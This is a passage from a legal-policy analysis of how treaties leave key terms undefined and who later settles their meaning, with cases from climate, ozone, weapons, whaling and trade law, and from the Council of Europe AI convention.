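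The Annex I countries met this target as a group, with emissions in 2000 more than 6% below those of 1990. They met it because the economic collapse of the former communist states in the 1990s reduced emissions by more than they increased in many of the other countries. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a soft interim target changes what governments do.

The International Court of Justice did not rule on how much Article 4 demands until 2025. It found the duties legally binding, citing the word "shall", the procedures for checking compliance, and the reports that members had been submitting for years. Some are duties of result, such as producing the inventory. Others are duties of conduct, which a state breaches only if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. The court also held that a state required to adopt climate policies does not comply by adopting them "as a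 mere formality", because the policies must be capable of achieving the required goal.

That last point may give the undefined term more influence than the drafters expected. A court has to know the goal to judge whether a policy could achieve it, and the convention describes the policies as "consistent with the objective". A vague objective could then become part of the test for whether a state has breached an otherwise clear duty. This is an inference from two parts of the opinion. Advisory opinions are not binding, and a government could defend itself with the many qualifications in Article 4. For instance, all members may take account of national priorities and circumstances, and developing countries' obligations depend on the money they receive.

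Interim duties need a set date for reviewing whether they are adequate. Article 4 required the first conference to review the adequacy of the Annex I commitments in light of the best available science and to take "appropriate action". Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* describes "general agreement" when the conference opened in 1995 that the commitments were inadequate, though not about what to do. Small island states and Germany had already tabled draft protocols. The review led the conference to open the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol, even though oil exporters had tried to secure a rule that any protocol would need consensus.

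The convention also required a second review by the end of 1998, which has never taken place. Developing countries wanted to examine whether the rich countries had carried out their commitments, while the rich countries wanted to examine whether the commitments were enough to meet the objective. Depledge found in 2019 that the item had sat "in abeyance" on successive conference agendas since 1998. The wording may have contributed, since the word "adequacy" appears in the sentence ordering the first review but not in the one ordering the second. Neither sentence sets a default, such as a stricter limit that would apply if the members missed the deadline, so those who disliked the question lost nothing by letting it wait.

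The Vienna Convention's interim duties were weaker from the start. Members had to cooperate in research only "as appropriate". They had to report the measures they had taken, but later meetings would set the form and timing of the reports, so none was due at first. Kulovesi and colleagues note that negotiators often soften a "shall" in this way, and they advise drafters to write duties clearly enough that it is "fairly obvious" whether a state has complied. The research duty does not meet that standard because it is qualified by "as appropriate".

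### The ozone treaties and their adjustable limits

Governments acted without waiting for a formal finding of "adverse effects". Two months after they adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, before the field evidence tying the loss to CFCs was public, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It listed five CFCs and three halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) and required production and use of the CFCs to fall by half by the end of the century. The convention's general wording had given negotiators a reason to meet, but the protocol did not depend on it, because inspectors could check compliance by counting tonnes.

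The protocol also has an unusual rule for tightening those limits, which UNEP's *Article 2*, a page of the UN Environment Programme, sets out. The steps are:

- Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and costs.
- A proposal to cut a listed chemical further, or sooner, goes to all members at least six months before they meet.
- The members try to reach consensus. If they have exhausted every effort, they may vote.
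- A proposal passes with two-thirds of those voting, provided this includes a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5 of the protocol and a majority of the others.
- The decision binds every member six months after the UN circulates it. No parliament has to ratify it, and a state that voted against has no right to opt out.

The earlier voting rule, as reproduced by UNEP, required the two-thirds to represent at least half of all consumption of the listed chemicals, which favoured the industrialised countries that used most of them. An amendment also reproduced by UNEP replaced this requirement with the two majorities in 1990, when the industrialised members wanted large developing countries to join. Either group can now block an adjustment.

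The members have used the procedure often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018. A notice in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) records a set of adjustments that the members adopted on 7 December 1995, most of which took effect "for all Parties" about eight months later, on 5 August 1996.

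UNEP's list does not record whether any of them went to a vote, and lawyers generally describe them as consensus decisions. The voting rule could still have mattered, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain. Kulovesi and colleagues observe that diplomats avoid voting, but that whether they reach consensus can depend on how they think a vote would go.

The quick procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The members used both routes at their 1997 meeting in Montreal. According to the United Nations notice, the adjustments would take effect after six months. The amendment needed twenty ratifications and took more than two years to come into force. Governments therefore had some protection when they joined, because they knew which of their industries a later vote could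 affect.

Other treaties let members refuse updates. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic pollutants began with 12 chemicals, and its members later agreed to add 20 more. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, reports that Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China 11. The Stockholm list is formally easier to extend than the Montreal one, but its members no longer share a single list.

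| What the members want to change | How they adopt the change | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol: limits on a listed chemical | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | All members, after six months |
| Montreal Protocol: a new chemical | Consensus or two-thirds, then national ratification | Members that ratify |
| Vienna Convention: a new technical annex | Consensus or three-quarters | All members except those that object within six months |
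| Stockholm Convention: a new chemical | Consensus or three-quarters | All members except those that opt out or have reserved the right to decide each time |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: a chemical on its schedules | No objection within 90 days to a recommendation by the Executive Council, otherwise a decision of all the members | All members, 180 days after notice |

### Bans defined by purpose

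The ozone treaties control chemicals by name, so they don't cover a new chemical until it is added. The biological and chemical weapons conventions avoid this by banning items according to their intended use. The chemical convention's general rule covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on living processes. Holders need a permitted purpose, and the types and amounts they keep must fit it. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

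None of this refers to a chemical formula, which is why the rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The biological convention likewise covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it reached genetically engineered products that its drafters could hardly have foreseen in 1972.

The chemical convention's three schedules only guide declarations and inspections, with the tightest rules for substances like sarin that have almost no peaceful use. Chlorine is on none of them because water companies and factories use it in huge quantities, but a barrel of chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. The schedules can therefore lag behind the science without leaving new weapons outside the ban. The members first changed the schedules in 2019, when they agreed to add the Novichok agents.

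The ban covers more because it depends on intention, but this also makes breaches harder to prove. Inspectors can measure a chemical, but they have to infer its intended use from quantities, equipment and secrecy. The biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it, ran a vast germ weapons programme in breach of it, and faced no international inspection that could have established the breach.

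The limits of the permitted purposes are also unclear. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how it worked. American officials regarded this as defensive research. Critics pointed out that the convention bans delivery devices in a separate clause that does not mention a protective exception. The chemical convention has had the same problem with "law enforcement", which it leaves undefined. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, and more than 120 hostages died. The members did not decide until 2021, by a vote, that spraying such chemicals is not a law enforcement purpose.

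A purpose test would suit proposed AI red lines on uses such as mass surveillance or deceiving voters, where a person is pursuing an aim. It would suit red lines on self-replication or resisting shutdown much less well, because people worry most that a system will do these things without anyone intending it, and a ban based on intent would not cover that case.

### Signs of a badly placed term

An undefined objective has no practical effect without interim duties. Drafters can check for this problem before signature by asking, for each "shall" in the text, which governments would have to act differently in the first year. If every government's legal advisers report that its existing law is already enough, the treaty changes nothing yet and may never do so.

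With a threshold, the warning sign is usually a passive verb. "Should it be found" leaves out who must do the finding, so no one is responsible for it. Negotiators can fix this by naming a body and a date, or they can do what the ozone negotiators did and agree on a list that doesn't depend on the finding.

Arguments over who a treaty covers can go on for decades after the negotiators thought they had settled its scope. A list of countries stops the argument at first but then goes out of date. The climate convention has no rule for moving a country into Annex I as it grows richer, and by 2018 so many groups wanted their special circumstances recognized that the conference had to take the subject off its formal agenda to avoid a wider fight.

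Constructive ambiguity is most dangerous in a prohibition, and Kulovesi and colleagues advise negotiators to avoid it wherever they can. They warn that governments may not have actually agreed, that officials at home will not know how to carry out the treaty, and that a compliance committee may later have to choose a reading that no negotiator foresaw. One simple test is to give a ban's supporters the same few real cases and have each delegation judge privately whether the ban covers each one. Disagreement on one or two cases is normal. If they disagree on most of them, they have agreed on a term but not yet on what it prohibits.

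Interim duties fail when they become permanent, and the clearest sign is an agenda item that every conference defers to the next. Adjustable lists can fail in two other ways. Members may refuse additions, which is foreseeable if they reserve that right when they join. Officials and companies may also start to treat the list as the whole ban, and defend a new poison by arguing that it isn't listed.

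## Choosing who will settle the meaning

Someone eventually gives every undefined treaty term a meaning, even if it is only the ministry that has to apply it. Drafters can choose who that will be. The usual candidates, roughly from least to most constraining for a reluctant state, are each member state for itself, a committee of experts, a conference that makes recommendations, a conference that makes decisions, the members acting through an amendment or protocol, and a court. The main exception to this order is the amendment. A state can avoid it by declining to ratify, so it may constrain that state less than a conference decision the state did not block.

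### Each state for itself

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, lets a government authorize a manufacturer to copy a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Normally the manufacturer must first try to negotiate a licence. The government can waive that step in a "national emergency", a term TRIPS does not define. In Doha in 2001, WTO members agreed that each of them has "the right to determine" what counts as one, and that epidemics such as HIV/AIDS and malaria can qualify.

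Brazil had already defined a national emergency, in a 1999 decree, as an imminent danger to the public, even if only in part of the country. Argentina's 1995 patent law lets the executive authorise the use of a patent for reasons of "health emergency or national security" and judge when such reasons exist. A dam collapse in a single Brazilian state would fit Brazil's definition, but Argentina's government would have to present the same kind of disaster as a matter of health or security.

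This difference does little harm, because a licence applies only to patents in the country that grants it. In its best-known case, Brazil overrode Merck's patent on the HIV drug efavirenz in 2007 on public-interest grounds, so it did not need its definition.

Even a self-judging clause may leave a state less freedom than it expects. Another WTO rule lets a member take the security measures "it considers necessary" during an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could decide for itself whether such an emergency existed.

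Self-definition is more troubling when a treaty exists to protect people from their own government. The 1995 Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, a Council of Europe treaty, obliges its members to protect the languages, education and culture of national minorities. It does not define "national minority", because the drafters concluded that no definition could win general support. When they signed or ratified it, many states declared which groups they meant. Germany named its Danes, Sorbs, Frisians, and Sinti and Roma, provided they were German citizens. Denmark named only the German minority in South Jutland. By the two governments' accounts, the treaty therefore protected Roma citizens of Germany but not Roma citizens of Denmark. Malta and Liechtenstein declared that they had no national minorities and were joining out of solidarity.

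The open definition still did not bring everybody in. France has never signed, because its constitutional doctrine recognises only one French people.

### Expert committees

The minorities convention adds a check. Each member reports every five years to an Advisory Committee of independent experts, which visits the country and publishes an opinion. A committee of governments then adopts its own conclusions. The experts accept that states have some freedom to choose which groups to protect, but they examine whether the choice is arbitrary. They criticised Denmark for excluding groups such as the Roma and the Faroese from the outset, but Denmark kept its list. They also raised the case of the Cornish with the United Kingdom, which recognised them as a national minority in 2014, sixteen years after it joined the treaty. Cornish campaigners had also been asking for recognition for years, so the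 experts were not the only influence.

A committee like this cannot impose its reading. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), the treaty that created an expert body determines how much weight its views carry, and a state's silence should not be presumed to mean that it accepts them. Denmark could have ignored the committee's opinion without conceding anything in law. Drafters who don't want governments to ignore such opinions can require a public reply, with reasons, within a fixed time.

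### What counts as an agreed reading

When states disagree about a treaty term, lawyers start from Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Courts apply both articles as customary law, so the rules also cover states that never joined the convention, such as the United States.

Article 31 requires an interpreter to read the words in good faith and give them their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take into account any subsequent agreement among the parties on how to read the treaty, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. Under Article 32, the interpreter may consult other material, such as the negotiating record, to confirm a reading or to settle the meaning when the Article 31 reading is still ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. This material can include practice by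 only some of the parties.

These rules give limited help with constructive ambiguity, because negotiators chose the word for its loose ordinary meaning and the record of their talks will probably support both readings. A subsequent agreement is therefore the best hope of settling the meaning, so what qualifies as one matters a good deal.

The fullest guidance is in the *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. Under these conclusions, a conference decision is a subsequent agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" on how to interpret the treaty, whatever its form or the procedure for adopting it. A resolution qualifies, and so does a decision recorded in the minutes. The parties must share an understanding that they know about and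 accept, but it need not be legally binding.

Consensus alone does not meet this test, because a delegation may stay quiet about a text it thinks is wrong. Many conference decisions also do not concern the treaty's meaning. Parties to the tobacco control convention, for example, agreed on a list of ways to pay for regulating cigarettes, including taxes and licence fees. The Commission reads that decision as a set of options, though by adopting it the parties implicitly accepted that every option was compatible with the treaty.

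The Commission presumes that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it, so a state can object that a supposed interpretation is really an amendment. An interpreter must weigh a valid subsequent agreement alongside other considerations, giving it more weight if it is clear and specific, but it does not bind a court as the treaty's own text does. Such an agreement tends to last, because a state that accepted a common reading cannot in good faith simply disown it later.

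### Recommendations by a conference

Some treaties ask their conference to recommend how members should carry out a vague duty. The clearest example in Rioseco's *Conferences of the Parties beyond international environmental law* is the tobacco convention, which instructs its conference to propose guidelines on particular articles. The conferences for the cluster munitions and corruption treaties lack this explicit power. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows its conference to make recommendations on interpretation.

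The tobacco convention requires members to provide "protection" from smoke in workplaces and indoor public places, but it does not specify how much. In 2007, two years after the treaty took effect, its conference adopted guidelines under which protection meant completely smoke-free spaces. The guidelines rejected ventilation and designated smoking rooms as ineffective. Inspectors can check whether a space meets this standard, though many members still allow smoking rooms. The World Health Organization's lawyer has argued that decisions of this conference "undoubtedly" count as subsequent agreements. Under the Commission's more cautious test, that depends on what each decision contains and whether the members really agreed.

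Whaling is the best-known case of recommendations that failed the test. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", but does not define research. Its members, meeting as the International Whaling Commission, can change the binding catch limits by a three-quarters vote, although a state that objects in time is exempt. The Commission's recommendations bind nobody and, according to *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*, need only a simple majority.

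The Whaling Commission's members voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which applied to Japan after the 1986–87 season. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic the next season, and over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales. A second programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the Commission's resolutions amounted to a subsequent agreement that governments could license killing whales for research only where no other method would work.

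The International Court of Justice (2014) rejected the argument for two reasons. First, members had adopted many of the resolutions without the support of every state, and in particular without Japan's, so those resolutions could not show what the parties had agreed. Second, the resolutions that passed by consensus were less strict. One from 1986 recommended that states take into account whether non-lethal methods were feasible, while the stricter wording, that killing should be exceptional, came in a 1995 resolution that lacked consensus.

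This problem is hard to avoid where a simple majority can pass a recommendation. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* notes that most whaling resolutions on research permits since the moratorium had received negative votes. Such resolutions state the majority's position, but each negative vote is evidence that the parties do not all share it. Recommendations still had some force in the case, because the court held that members have a duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission and must therefore give "due regard" to calls to assess non-lethal methods.

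### Decisions by a conference

A conference decision that every member accepts can settle a term's meaning without ratification by national parliaments. In 1991, for instance, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed at a review conference that its ban on "biological agents" covers those harmful to animals and plants as well as to people.

The members of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste used the same method to settle a badly drafted clause. In 1995 they adopted an amendment banning exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones. It would take effect once three-quarters of "the Parties who accepted them" had ratified it, but it was unclear whether that meant three-quarters of the members in 1995 or of the larger membership at the time of counting. In 2011 the conference chose the 1995 membership by consensus, although some delegations had thought a formal amendment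 was necessary. Japan put on record that it preferred the other reading and accepted this one "only in this particular instance". The ban took effect in 2019.

Japan's statement illustrates a useful compromise in which a state allows one decision without accepting the principle behind it. This makes agreement easier but weakens the decision as a precedent.

### The climate conference and its missing voting rule

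Most environmental conferences try for consensus and can vote if they can't reach it. According to the UNCCD, the UN's desertification convention, the Basel Convention's rules allow a two-thirds vote "as a last resort". The climate conference has no such rule for ordinary decisions. Officials drafted one, known as rule 42, before the first conference in 1995, but members never adopted it, for reasons Joanna Depledge explains in Carbon Brief.

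The climate convention required the first conference to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so countries that opposed voting could block any rule that allowed it. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted that all decisions of substance should require consensus. American lobbyists with fossil-fuel links advised them, sometimes whispering to delegates during meetings, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. The United States and some European states wanted consensus on financial decisions, where developing countries could outvote them. An attempt to resolve this by requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients failed.

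The conference has worked on provisional rules ever since. The climate convention (UNFCCC) applied all the draft rules except rule 42 from the start. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025) reports that the Brazilian presidency proposed letting the draft rules continue automatically and ending discussion of the item, while keeping it on future provisional agendas.

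Under consensus, one state's power to block a decision depends partly on who chairs the conference. In 2010 the Mexican president of the climate conference overruled Bolivia, arguing that consensus does not mean unanimity. In 2012 the Qatari president brought down the gavel while Russia was asking to speak. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that chairs had previously ignored OPEC or Bolivia, but never a country as powerful as Russia. It quoted Raúl Estrada, who led the Kyoto talks, calling consensus "a situation that the chairman has to feel in his guts". In June 2013 Russia blocked the work of one of the convention's permanent bodies for an entire session over how the conference makes decisions. A small state may be able to delay a decision, but a powerful one can also disrupt later work if it is ignored.

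An overruled state can also still dispute the decision's legal effect. The Commission concluded that a decision cannot be a subsequent agreement if a member objected to the consensus, and it considered Bolivia's case on that basis. It discussed a similar case from 2002, when the chair of the biodiversity conference declared guidelines on invasive species adopted despite Australia's formal objection. A chair could therefore declare a definition of an undefined term adopted over an objection, but a court would have good reason not to treat it as the parties' agreed reading.

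Ambitious states can also use the veto. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that at last month's conference in Antalya, Turkey, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. The conference president, Murat Kurum, told delegates that some parties objected and that the decisions "have not been adopted", according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). The advocacy group Third World Network blames the EU for the collapse. Its report, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), adds that members also failed to agree on the agenda item about decision-making, which passed automatically to the next conference. In *The Pacific COP that wasn't* (2026), the blogger Goodfellow quotes a letter in which Panama demanded simple-majority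 decisions where consensus fails and promised to block any outcome without that reform.

### Amendments and protocols

An amendment changes the treaty's words, so nobody can argue that it is merely advice. It is also the slowest route. The climate convention allows its members to adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote, but the amendment then binds only the states that ratify it. An amendment adopted in December 2012 extended the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits to 2013 through 2020, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

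In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around the missing voting rule by proposing to write voting into the convention itself. Such an amendment needed the support of only three-quarters of the members. The plan might have left the conference with some members who had accepted voting and others who had not. It never gathered enough support, and members stopped discussing it in 2018.

A protocol has the same weakness for a drafter who worries about a particular state, since that state need not join. According to Rioseco, the tobacco convention's members can adopt a protocol by three-quarters of those voting. They adopted one on the illicit tobacco trade in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. Protocols suit members who want to go further than the rest, but they have little effect on a state that signed the parent treaty because of its vague wording and intends to go no further.

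### Courts

Only a court can bind a state to a reading it has argued against, as the court did to Japan in the whaling case. Japan argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge whether a programme was research, but the court held that the answer "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Near the end of the hearings, Japan had already accepted that the test was whether a government's decision was objectively reasonable.

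The judges did not define "scientific research". Australia had offered four criteria, largely from one of its expert witnesses:

- a defined and achievable question
- suitable methods, with killing only as a last resort
- peer review
- no harm to whale stocks

The court thought these described well-conceived science and were not an interpretation of the treaty. It asked instead whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims, considering factors such as how Japan chose its sample sizes, how many whales it actually caught and what science resulted. By twelve votes to four it found that JARPA II did not qualify, and it ordered Japan to revoke the permits. A court can therefore settle a dispute over an undefined term without defining it, and other governments learn how judges will test their conduct.

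By the dates in the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the case took three years and ten months from Australia's application, which is less time than some treaty amendments take. The ruling formally bound only the states in the case, but the Whaling Commission's *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014) called it a "highly authoritative guide" for everyone else.

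Japan stopped JARPA II, but in 2015 it started a smaller Antarctic programme and excluded disputes over marine living resources from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. States must consent before the court can hear a case against them, and most treaties let members leave. The court can give advisory opinions, like the 2025 one on climate change, without the consent of any particular state, but these are not binding.

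| Who settles the meaning | Effect on a state that disagrees | Usual vote | Time taken in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state | None | None | Brazil defined "national emergency" by a single decree |
| Expert committee | Must take part in the review, need not agree | Consensus or a majority of the experts | UK recognised the Cornish 16 years after joining |
| Conference recommendation | At most a duty to consider it | Consensus or a majority | First tobacco guidelines 2 years after the treaty took effect |
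| Conference decision | Interpreters must weigh it if all parties truly agreed | Consensus, sometimes with a last-resort vote | "Biological agents" clarified 19 years after the treaty opened for signature |
| Amendment or protocol | None unless it ratifies | Consensus or three-quarters, then ratification | Kyoto extension took 8 years |
| Court | Binding on the states in the case | Majority of the judges | Whaling case took 3 years 10 months |

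### Flexibility, divergence and capture

Letting each state define a term does little harm when the effects stay at home, but it is a poor choice when one member's loose reading endangers the rest. Brazil and Argentina can disagree for decades about what counts as an emergency without hurting each other. Governments could therefore tolerate different national definitions of social scoring by AI far more easily than different definitions of an AI system that replicates without authorisation, because copies of such a system could spread across borders.

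A shared interpreter reduces conflicting readings but gives interested parties one place to apply pressure. The lobbyists at the early climate talks needed only a few friendly delegations, because consensus gave every delegation a veto. Expert bodies have less obvious weaknesses. Governments nominate most members of the Whaling Commission's scientific committee, which generally avoids adopting a majority view when its members are split. An AI panel would also face conflicts of interest, because many of the people who understand frontier systems work for, or hold shares in, the companies that build them. The tobacco convention requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry, but an AI treaty could hardly exclude developers, because it would need their knowledge. It could publish panel members' financial interests and bar company employees from voting.

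Governments can capture the process too. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, Canada, Mexico and the United States could jointly issue interpretations that bound arbitrators. In 2001 they declared that "fair and equitable treatment" of foreign investors meant no more than the minimum that customary international law already required. This narrowed a vague phrase without ratification, and the three governments were the defendants in the cases that depended on its meaning. Investors complained that the governments had changed the rules while cases were under way.

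That power worked quickly because only three governments had to agree. A treaty with a hundred or more members needs a voting rule, and the climate convention shows the risk of leaving it for later. The convention set a three-quarters majority for amendments, which remains in force, but left the rule for ordinary decisions to the first conference, where a few states could block it. A drafter who wants a conference to define a term by vote should put the vote, the majority and the legal effect of the result in the treaty text, before any state knows which definition it will be voting on.

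## What the Council of Europe AI convention leaves undefined

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). It opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty defines an AI system but leaves each member to decide what to require of private companies, when people affected by AI should get extra protection, and whether to ban any uses. A conference of the members may advise them on these questions, but the treaty gives no court the power to overrule their decisions.

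### Why the drafters chose a framework

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* reports that the options included a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, updates to existing treaties on cybercrime and data protection, and a new treaty. The new treaty could be either a framework convention or an ordinary one with concrete obligations and rights for individuals.

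The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) listed three reasons for choosing a framework, according to the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Detailed legal obligations for AI could be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves to a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

Of these, only the worry about acting too early is likely to fade with time. The committee finished its study in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, and governments have learned a lot about AI since. But the treaty sets no date for reviewing whether detailed obligations are still premature, and a government that joined because the wording was loose will have little reason to raise the question.

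A second committee negotiated the text between 2022 and March 2024. The EU and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. A drafting group discussed the contentious points in private. When Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the negotiating record in 2025, officials replied that the states' positions were not public. Anyone who later tries to settle an ambiguous term from the negotiating history will therefore have little more than the published drafts and the Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty. The report opens with a warning that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

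### "AI system" has a definition

Article 2 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output can be anything from a forecast or a piece of text to a decision, and it may affect the physical world or a virtual one. The drafters took this wording from the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023, partly so that international instruments would use the same term.

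The Explanatory Report says the convention's definition of an AI system excludes simpler software that only carries out rules written by people. The definition leaves out a tax calculator that applies a fixed formula but covers a model that has learned from old tax returns to flag suspicious new ones. Members may specify the definition further in their own law but may not limit its scope. A government could therefore publish a list of examples but could not exempt every system below a certain size.

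The broad definition closes one loophole, since no government can escape the treaty by calling its AI ordinary software. States probably found it easy to accept because few duties follow from it automatically. If the treaty banned or licensed AI systems, the definition would determine which products were legal, and companies would have fought over it. Instead, the more demanding duties depend on separate thresholds that each government sets for itself.

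The drafters left other words open on purpose. The treaty covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems. The Explanatory Report gives eight examples, from planning and data collection to retirement, but no complete list, because the stages may change with the technology. Article 5 protects "democratic institutions and processes". The drafters admit that this phrase has no commonly agreed definition, so they describe typical features of democracies, such as free elections and independent judges. Earlier, Russia, then still a member, had wanted the notion of "democratic" AI reconsidered, according to minutes published by the Council of Europe (2020).

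### What governments must ask of companies

Article 3 requires members to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a ministry's benefits system. For all other private activity, which includes most of what AI companies do, members must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

Each member has to declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The drafters state that the duty is binding but does not require new legislation, and that administrative and even voluntary measures may count. A government could rely partly on an industry code of conduct. It can also change its declaration at any time, and the clause does not prevent it from moving to the looser option.

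Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's register of treaties, gives the text of three declarations:

- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors.
- The EU will do the same for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, by means of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk.
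- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not name.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because both let governments choose what kind of measure to take. The EU's declaration is more informative than the other two because it points to a law that anyone can read. It would be hard to judge Ukraine's conduct against its declaration. Most signatories haven't made a declaration, and they can wait until they ratify. They include the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, as well as Britain, Canada and Japan.

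Some of the treaty's supporters had wanted it to go further. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the finished draft but had called for an instrument "addressed to all stakeholders".

### When people affected by AI get extra protection

The treaty's most practical benefits for individuals depend on two phrases. Under Article 14, governments must ensure that AI systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights" are documented and that, where appropriate, the information is given to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Article 15 requires procedural safeguards where a system "significantly impacts" the enjoyment of human rights, and the drafters mention human review as an example.

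The treaty does not define how much is "significant" or "substantial." The drafters call these terms thresholds and leave each member to decide whether a given system meets them. Each member must interpret the terms consistently with the human rights law that applies to it. European members are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, but Canada and Japan are not, so the minimum standard for the same term differs between members.

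Stoyanova objects that human rights law does not normally require a harm to be significant before it offers a remedy. A minor interference may justify a simpler procedure than a grave one, but some procedure is still available. She thinks the thresholds create two tiers of harm. The practical damage is smaller than this suggests, because the treaty leaves existing rights intact and the thresholds apply only to the extra duties. But those duties are how people find out that a machine was involved. Someone refused a loan because of an undocumented model may still have a legal remedy and never learn that there was anything to complain about.

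The convention also requires governments only to "seek to ensure" that people are told they are dealing with a machine, "as appropriate for the context". The drafters say a chatbot on a government website would probably require notice, but police need not give it where doing so would defeat the purpose of using the system.

### Uses "incompatible" with human rights

Article 16(4) is the closest the treaty comes to a red line. Each member "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

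The drafters confirm that each member decides whether a use is incompatible and whether to ban it or respond more mildly. They add that governments should first look for ways to reduce the risk, and consider a ban only if the risk is unacceptable. They also expect a ban to come with a review procedure, so that a government can lift it when the risk has fallen.

Stoyanova describes the duty to assess as procedural, and a government could comply without prohibiting anything. Read literally, the duty applies only where a member "considers such uses incompatible", so a government that finds no use incompatible need not assess anything. Another member could allege bad faith, but it would have to show that the government held a view it had never expressed.

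The clause also applies only to uses of AI. It could cover social scoring or mass surveillance, but it fits poorly with the behaviours on the red-lines campaign's list, such as a system copying itself without permission. Members would have to deal with those under their general duty in Article 16 to identify, prevent and mitigate risks.

### One welfare system in two countries

A hypothetical case shows how far two members could differ without either clearly breaking the treaty. Suppose welfare offices in countries A and B buy the same software, which is trained on past fraud cases and scores every benefit claim. Claims in the top 5% go to a caseworker, who can suspend payment during an investigation. A claimant in each country loses six weeks' income and is then cleared.

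Both governments must accept that the software is an AI system, because it infers its scores from data, and both must apply the convention, because a welfare office is a public authority. They can reason differently about the questions that remain.

| Question left to each member | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system "significantly affect human rights"? | Yes. Many claimants have no other income, so a suspension can cost them their home. | No. The suspension is temporary, and the office repays anyone it clears. |
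| Did it "substantially inform" the decision? | Yes. The caseworker would never have opened the file without the score. | No. The score only sorts the queue, and the caseworker reads the file and decides. |
| Is the use "incompatible" with human rights? | Possibly. The government suspends the software while it checks whether the scores discriminate. | No. It sees no need to consider a ban. |
| What does the claimant receive? | An explanation good enough to contest the decision, a route for complaints and human review | The ordinary appeal that already existed |

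Country B's reading is defensible, but human rights law still sets an outer limit. In 2020 a Dutch court held that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Stoyanova cites the case as an example of national courts developing human rights law in this area. A claimant in country B might win on the same argument, but under the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the AI treaty.

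The gap widens if a private bank uses similar software to reject loans. A country with a declaration like Norway's would have to ask the same questions about the bank, while a country with one like Ukraine's could choose measures that don't require asking them.

### Security, defence and unreleased systems

The treaty allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their obligations where their regions hold the power. Governments that want more freedom can use the treaty's exemptions.

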